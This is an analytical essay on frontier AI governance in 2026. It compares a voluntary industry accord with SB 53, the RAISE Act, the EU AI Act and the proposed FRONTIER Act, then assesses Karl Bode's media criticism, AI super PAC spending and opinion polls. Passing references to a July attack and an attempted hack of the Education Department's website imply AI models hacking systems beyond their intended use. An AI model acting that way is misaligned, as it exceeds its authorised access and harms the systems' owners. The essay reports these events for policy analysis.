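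A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. It sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. It also calls for outside evaluators to examine most new models of this kind, and for each company's board or one of its committees to oversee the risks. These provisions are quite close to the accord's third and fourth layers, and EU officials published the code fourteen months before the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show compliance another way.

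OpenAI reported the July attack to the Commission's AI Office as well as to the public, according to LawAI. The Act may not have required a report, because its duties apply to models on the European market and it is less clear whether they cover models still in testing.

| | Whose models are covered | Must publish a safety framework | Outside audit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | The six signatories' | No | Yes, but with no deadline for finishing | Voluntary, since September 2026 |
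| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | Yes | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yearly, from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a model above 10²⁵ operations in the EU | No | Expected by the voluntary code | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

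### The four layers beside the laws

The statutes already cover much of the accord's first layer, internal controls. In California, a large developer must have a framework and follow it, and in Europe, the developer must actually reduce the risks. But one promise in the accord, that no model will hack into systems in unintended ways, goes further than any of these laws. The attempted hack of the Education Department's website, for example, fell far below California's threshold for catastrophe.

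On the second layer, the accord calls for a specific team to check that staff follow the framework, while SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it makes sure they do. The signatories have also agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. California law requires companies to tell their directors what whistleblowers report, but it doesn't require a board committee to make sure the problems are fixed.

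Unlike the accord, the laws require publication and incident reports and set penalties. A signatory that complies with both will therefore do somewhat more than one that complies with either alone.

SB 53 could also make parts of the accord enforceable. The framework a company publishes in California has to describe its internal governance and its use of outside assessors, so a signatory that has set up a checking team and hired an auditor will describe them there. If it later disbands the team without changing the framework, California's attorney general could seek a fine. The company can amend its framework, but it has to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

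### The order against state laws

Trump tried to stop laws like these before he signed the accord. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and attacked the "patchwork" of state rules. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) examines it section by section. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them. It also asked the FCC and the FTC to look for ways to override state law, and asked Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

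The order couldn't repeal any state law. Overriding state law with federal law, known as pre-emption, generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation Congress has authorised. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out that an order doesn't give the Justice Department grounds to sue, so its lawyers would have to find a conflict with a federal statute or the Constitution.

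Bullock doubts that they could find one in the frontier laws. The most likely constitutional argument is that states may not burden interstate trade too heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law on how farmers keep pigs, and held that such state laws are usually valid unless they deliberately favour local businesses. SB 53 treats developers in Texas and San Francisco the same.

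The threat to the grants was more serious. Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion in broadband money was at stake, and expects the threat to influence small, rural states more than California or New York, which can afford to lose the money. He also notes that a leaked draft of the order attacked SB 53 by name, while the version Trump signed did not.

The order hasn't had the effect Trump wanted on frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said in his *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework* (2026) that the framework takes some steps in the right direction but "lacks significant substance".

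#### The patchwork and China

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is partly justified for AI companies in general. The Brennan Center counted more than 149 important AI laws in at least 40 states by July 2025, on subjects such as healthcare and hiring. A start-up that sells hiring software nationwide may well need a lawyer for each state.

The patchwork argument is much weaker against the three frontier laws. They exempt start-ups and are so similar that a developer can write one framework for all of them. The reporting deadlines in California and New York differ, but a company that always reports within 72 hours will usually meet both. Bullock describes SB 53 as requiring little more than the safety protocols that every frontier developer already publishes. The patchwork could get worse if more states adopt stricter rules, but that is a reason for Congress to write one good national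 law rather than a reason to have none.

The administration's other argument is competition with China, which Trump also used to justify the December order, according to a summary by O'Brien and Miller. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that if America's technological lead is a matter of national security, the administration can treat any slowdown as dangerous in itself.

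This argument is serious when applied to a slowdown like the one Amodei wants. If American companies trained fewer models and Chinese companies didn't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world much safer. An agreement between the two countries is the obvious remedy, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed that idea too.

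The argument hardly applies to audits and incident reports. A framework costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model, and California doesn't make developers wait for approval. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 in June disrupted an American developer far more than having to publish reports is likely to. China also regulates its developers, who generally have to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect model weights, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them.

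### The FRONTIER Act

Attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws have failed when they offered little in return. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on such laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Another attempt that November, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

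In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a compromise draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined pre-emption with safety duties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that in July the two legislators put its frontier section into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. This bill is the main AI safety bill before Congress and covers nearly everything in the accord except the board committee.

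The bill has three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it deploys a new one, and notify a new under secretary in the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it, and publish the audit report with sensitive passages removed.

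Very large developers, defined as those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time, and a developer couldn't limit that access to a single week, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. The organisation would also judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which the accord's auditor doesn't have to do.

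It would apply an odd standard, though, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use that test to justify a lot of danger, and an inspector with a background in cybersecurity would have no good way to argue against that.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day for defying an order, and $1 million per violation per day for most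 other violations.

This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Lutnick would have to make a written finding before giving that reason for a letter like the one he sent Anthropic in June. He might still cite a different danger under the export laws, so the bill would reduce but not remove the government's informal power over releases.

In exchange, states could no longer set their own rules requiring developers to publish frontier safety information, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and help enforce the law. The June draft would have limited pre-emption to three years, according to ArcaMax, but the summary of the July bill mentions no such limit.

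On paper, this looks like a good trade for safety. The country would get yearly audits, a power to stop a dangerous model and a definition of incidents that, as summarised, includes a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. But a future under secretary might enforce the law weakly, and the states couldn't make up for it. A time limit on pre-emption would be a sensible precaution.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress hadn't passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan's party will then be in charge, but Broadband Breakfast noted in June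 that her work with Obernolte had put her at odds with Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda.

### The Senate and Anthropic's draft

The Senate seemed close to a bill of its own in September. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was drafting one with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Gold's sources thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within a week. Cruz's involvement was encouraging because he had championed a "light-touch" approach the year before. But he described the bill's subject only as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which would leave out rogue agents. Bernie Sanders was planning a separate bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

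On 29 September, the day of the accord, opponents in the Senate reportedly blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews. The bill is still formally pending, but it has the same 3 January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

Some signatories have continued to ask for a law. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for one, proposing what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build national rules out of existing and pending state laws (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection".

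Anthropic went further and wrote a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the department. The bill would also pre-empt some state laws.

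Safety advocates were angry because Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, so a dangerous model could stay on the market during the court case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act first and the developer would have to challenge the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says it would arguably be harder to stop a dangerous model under the draft than it is today. That seems right, given how quickly Lutnick removed Fable.

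Anthropic replied that the draft put the proposals it had advocated since June into legal language. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as pacing development were too new. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objected that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for negotiation.

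A court hearing protects developers from an arbitrary official, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after June. But it could have kept the protection by letting the government act first and requiring a hearing within days, roughly as the FRONTIER Act does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. No lawmaker had introduced the draft when it leaked.

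### *Loper Bright* and the line about future law

Bode thinks the accord's sentence about "laws or regulations" is empty. He argues that the Supreme Court has made sure any regulator who tries to check corporate power will "get slapped in the face", and that Congress is "too corrupt to function". For the first claim, he links to an article about *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024.

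In that case, a federal agency had required some herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the fishing statute didn't clearly allow this. Since the 1984 *Chevron* case, judges had accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

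This weakens regulators, especially when they apply an old law to a new technology. If the FTC tried to use a 1914 statute on unfair business practices to create a full licensing system for AI, it would almost certainly lose in court. The Court had already ruled in 2022, in a case about power stations, that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance.

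But *Loper Bright* doesn't limit what Congress can write into a new law. The Court accepted that a statute may expressly give an agency discretion, in which case judges check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The FRONTIER Act gives such discretion by directing the under secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the verification organisations, and by allowing that official to raise the computing threshold. Much of the rest of the Act is written in numbers, such as 10²⁶ operations and 72 hours, which leave judges little to interpret.

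The decision would still matter where the wording is vague. Suppose the commerce secretary suspends a model that experts expect to become dangerous in four months, when a new tool for agents comes out. The developer argues that a risk four months away isn't "imminent". Under *Chevron*, a judge would probably have accepted the secretary's reading if it was reasonable. Now the judge would decide what "imminent" means, and might well side with the developer. Congress could prevent this by defining the word more precisely.

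*Loper Bright* also helps some of the people Bode wants to protect. The Brennan Center notes that judges no longer have to defer to the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission if those agencies claim that existing federal law overrides state AI laws. The decision is about federal agencies, so it doesn't stop California from enforcing SB 53.

Bode's criticism of Congress is better supported, since it has passed no general law on frontier models despite a year of incidents and several serious proposals. But he doesn't show that corruption is the reason, and disagreement over pre-emption explains at least part of the delay. Congress also isn't completely deadlocked. The House passed a bill on what data centers pay for electricity in the same week that the eleven AI bills were waiting, according to the Associated Press.

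The line about future law still has meaning despite the courts, but it is weak because it commits nobody to anything. It could also do harm if Congress took it literally, because a federal law that codified only the four layers and pre-empted the states would leave the signatories with fewer duties than they will have on 1 January 2027.

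## Karl Bode's case about the companies, the press and the voters

Bode published his essay the day after the lunch. He is a freelance reporter in Seattle who has covered telecoms, media and technology for about two decades. According to his Techdirt profile, he also studies affordable broadband at the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a nonprofit. He started his newsletter, The Fine Print, in 2026. In *About The Fine Print*, he complains that the corporate press increasingly fails to tell people honestly what is happening, especially about unchecked corporate power. He held this view before anyone had covered the accord, so he was likely to find examples of bad coverage, though that doesn't make him wrong.

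### The essay's argument

The essay is angry and often insulting, but it does contain an argument:

1. The accord is a set of generic, unenforceable recommendations, so it means nothing.
2. Corporations like schemes of this kind because they give people the impression that regulators, labour rights and privacy laws are unnecessary.
3. Tech companies are afraid of the public backlash against data centers, so they put on a performance with Trump.
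4. The press presented the performance as serious policy, because media owners gain financially from pretending that corruption doesn't exist.

Bode is mostly right about the text, though he overstates his case. The accord has no penalties, but its terms are promises rather than recommendations, and a company that broke one could face a deception case. Bode also puts quotation marks around a line of his own parody, about perhaps monitoring "your automated hacking software more carefully".

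Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a calmer version of the criticism a week later in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026). He objects that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a better objection than Bode's because it would still apply if every signatory kept its word.

Bode's general claim about self-regulation fits Facebook's Oversight Board better than it fits his other main example, the advertising industry's complaints body. Even if he were right about the text and the history, his claims about motives wouldn't follow. People staging a cynical performance would probably write a vague accord, but so would six competitors who had a week to agree on one page. Bode needs separate evidence of what the companies and the news organisations wanted, and his essay has little.

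### What the reports told readers

Bode complains that many outlets put "lies" in their headlines unchallenged. He shows screenshots and names Reuters, Politico and Axios. Some headlines fit the complaint. Axios put the word "constitution" in the headline of Basu's article, and The Jerusalem Post ran an early Reuters report under a headline about a "morally binding" accord. Neither headline included the word "voluntary".

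Other editors were more careful. CBS News used both of Trump's phrases in its headline but added "voluntary controls", so even people who read only the headline learned the most important fact, that the controls were voluntary. Political Wire, a site that summarises political news, called the deal vague in its headline, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026).

"Lies" is too strong a word for these phrases, because "morally binding" is a boast and "almost like a constitution" is a bad comparison. Editors also put Trump's words in quotation marks, so careful readers could tell they were his. But many people skim headlines, and some of them probably thought the president had imposed something on the industry.

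The articles were better than their headlines. Rugaber and colleagues, writing for the Associated Press (AP), called the accord voluntary in their first sentence and quoted two sceptical academics. Bode doesn't list the AP among the outlets he criticises. Basu summed up the terms as "police yourselves" and called the reference to future laws vague. He also wrote about the safety warnings that OpenAI's executives had dismissed, but he didn't quote an outside critic.

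Reuters improved its report during the evening. The early version began by saying that executives had "agreed to establish standards for AI". It also made the accord sound weaker than it is by describing the companies' promises as things the document "urges" or "requests". About two hours later, the version in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), had the word "voluntary" in its first sentence. That version quoted no critic of the accord, but it reported that most Americans thought AI companies had done too little about safety. It also noted that Trump gave no evidence for his claim that the government's new chatbot could not "in theory, be hacked into".

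The AP, Reuters and Axios all made clear that the companies had agreed to regulate themselves. Only the AP quoted outside critics. None of the three mentioned that the accord has no penalties, which was a failure because one sentence would have been enough.

Bode also complains that reporters ignored Trump's cuts to the country's cybersecurity defences and to its labour, environmental and consumer regulators. He has a point, since self-policing is riskier when public regulators are weak. The three reports also left out California's law, which already required most of the signatories to publish safety frameworks, so a reader could easily have concluded that the accord was the only safeguard.

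Politico's other coverage in 2026 doesn't seem to protect the industry. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the June order on model reviews as "the AI industry's latest victory" in avoiding heavier oversight. In March, E&E News, which Politico owns, covered an earlier White House deal meant to protect voters from the electricity costs of data centers. *What to know about Trump's AI deal* (Long and Behr, 2026) pointed out that the deal's language was nonbinding and gave reasons to doubt that it would work. This doesn't prove that Politico was as sceptical of the accord, but it counts against Bode's general theory.

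### The owners' interests

Bode shows that some headlines were credulous and that reporters left out useful context. He only infers that media owners' financial interests were the cause. He supports this with a link to his own earlier article, and doesn't cite an instruction from an owner or an account from anyone in a newsroom.

Bode could have pointed to some financial ties between AI companies and the press. OpenAI has content deals with the AP, The Guardian and Axel Springer, which owns Politico, and has paid for some of Axios's local newsrooms. Reuters has a deal with Meta. But these ties don't predict the coverage very well. The AP has had its deal since 2023 but still quoted the critics. The Guardian's first sentence, which Political Wire reproduces, described a "morally binding" agreement to put controls on AI and didn't call it voluntary. Neither organisation has a conventional corporate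 owner, since the AP is a nonprofit cooperative and The Guardian belongs to a trust that exists to protect its independence.

Bode's charge that the press has decided to pretend corruption doesn't exist is particularly hard to apply to Reuters. In its story on the accord, Reuters reported that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. It also reported that Google, SpaceX and Meta were among the sponsors of the event where Trump launched the government's chatbot, hours before he signed the accord with their leaders. On the day Bode published, Scripps News, another commercial broadcaster, ran a report on the industry's election spending, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Terpstra, 2026).

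Haste and habit explain the weak headlines at least as well. Trump posted the text late in the day, reporters had to file quickly, and he had supplied memorable phrases. Bode has criticised this habit. In April he was a guest of the podcaster Paris Marx, and *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism w/ Karl Bode* (Marx, 2026) describes their conversation about tech journalists who irresponsibly raise the profile of chief executives. That criticism fits the headlines of 29 September well, and it applies even if no owner wanted a particular story. Bode might reply that owners create the haste by cutting their newsrooms, which is plausible, but his essay makes a different claim.

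### Election money and lobbying

Bode's suspicion of the companies is much better supported, although most of the evidence isn't in his essay. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published on the day of the signing, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the midterm elections. Some went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and some to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The centre wants tighter rules on political money, and argues that the AI industry is copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily to fend off regulation.

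The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, has received much of its money from Brockman and investors in OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that these super PACs aimed to block state rules on AI and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Their best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress.

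The figures come from Sledge's investigation for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of it in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June.

Leading the Future then became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although its network had reported having $34 million in hand. Contested general election races had received 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

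Sledge attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. This is better evidence than the accord for Bode's claim that the industry fears the public, because a group that thought voters agreed with it would have little reason to avoid close races. Another, more ordinary explanation is that helping a candidate who is going to win anyway can be a cheap way to gain an ally in Congress.

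The companies' leaders also lobbied Trump directly before he postponed his order on voluntary model testing in May. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), citing Politico, lists Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks among the order's opponents. Fortune (2026) adds that Sacks reportedly warned Trump that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice. By the time Trump signed the order in June, the maximum review had fallen from 90 days to 30.

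Four months after he reportedly opposed that order, Zuckerberg drafted a pact under which the government does no testing. This is the best evidence that at least one signatory wanted the accord to keep regulators away, but it is circumstantial, because he may simply think that companies are better at testing.

### Disagreements among the signatories

Bode treats the companies as one group with one aim, but the record for 2026 doesn't support that. OpenAI reportedly backed the May order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour rules on AI safety, so some of the $180 million funded campaigns opposing those funded by the rest. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes the same conflict in state races.

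The government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June changed some minds. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), again drawing on Politico, reports that executives wanted a formal framework because they found improvised orders worse than anything Biden had proposed. Amodei and Altman had also asked the government to act in September, and Amodei called the accord only "a start", which suggests he was not trying to convince voters that no further oversight was necessary.

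However, a company can ask for a law and still want a weak one. OpenAI has asked Congress for national rules while its president finances a campaign against state rules, and the bill Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some state laws.

Bode says the goal was to suggest that these companies don't need "any" government oversight. That fairly describes what Zuckerberg may have wanted, but it doesn't fit Amodei's position well. A safer claim is that all the signatories want a large say in which rules they get, and their spending supports that well.

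### Voters before and after the signing

The subtitle of Bode's essay says that tech and media giants are "desperate to convince the electorate" that real oversight isn't necessary. To do that, they would have to overcome widespread public concern. The Straits Times cites a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

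Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found even stronger feelings. In the survey, 86% supported requiring companies developing AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. It also found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The 86% may overstate support a little, since hardly anybody objects to "safety standards" in the abstract, but the question did mention a possible slowdown.

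The polls that came out after the signing were similar:

- MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), published on 2 October, reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.
- According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a new Reuters/Ipsos poll on 7 October found that most voters wanted the government to write new regulations.
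- A day later, Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of Americans had chosen "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll.

The most useful survey for judging the accord's effect is Navigator Research's, because the progressive polling project did all its interviews after the signing, on 1–5 October. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents, including 61% of Republicans, wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was six points higher than in December 2025, but a comparison over ten months can't isolate the accord's effect.

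Opinion of AI itself did improve. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46% had a favourable view of it and 45% an unfavourable one, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Republicans' views returned most of the way to their December level. Republicans may have followed Trump's lead, or September's alarm may have faded. Some of the change could also be chance.

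The accord probably had little to do with it, because 59% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the summit and the renaming of AI. Even among those who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

Trump gained little from the event. His handling of AI had 52% disapproval and 33% approval. The men standing behind him on the driveway weren't obvious choices to reassure the public either, since 53% had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg, 56% had an unfavourable view of Musk, and 83% didn't know who Amodei was.

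Navigator also asked people to choose the three groups they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33% and AI companies with 21%. These results support Bode less than the headline figures do, because the accord's outside auditors sound much like the experts people prefer. But the signatories choose and pay those auditors, and a voter who learned that might well group them with the companies.

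Bode's explanation of the backlash is shakier. He attributes it to data centers and says anger at them is partly a proxy for disgust at corruption and authoritarianism. In the Navigator survey, where people picked their two main concerns about AI from a list, 44% chose safety and security, 35% chose the economy, and 35% chose effects on society such as fake content. Higher energy costs, the usual complaint about data centers, didn't make the top three, though they can easily decide a local vote where a company plans to build one. The theory about authoritarianism also fits Republicans badly, because many of them oppose data centers but as a group they like Musk by a wide margin.

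AI was still a secondary issue when people voted. The share who put it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on had tripled since December, but only to 21%, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. On 5 November, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But it had an obvious interest in that interpretation, and many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway, since Democrats did well enough to win control of the next Congress.
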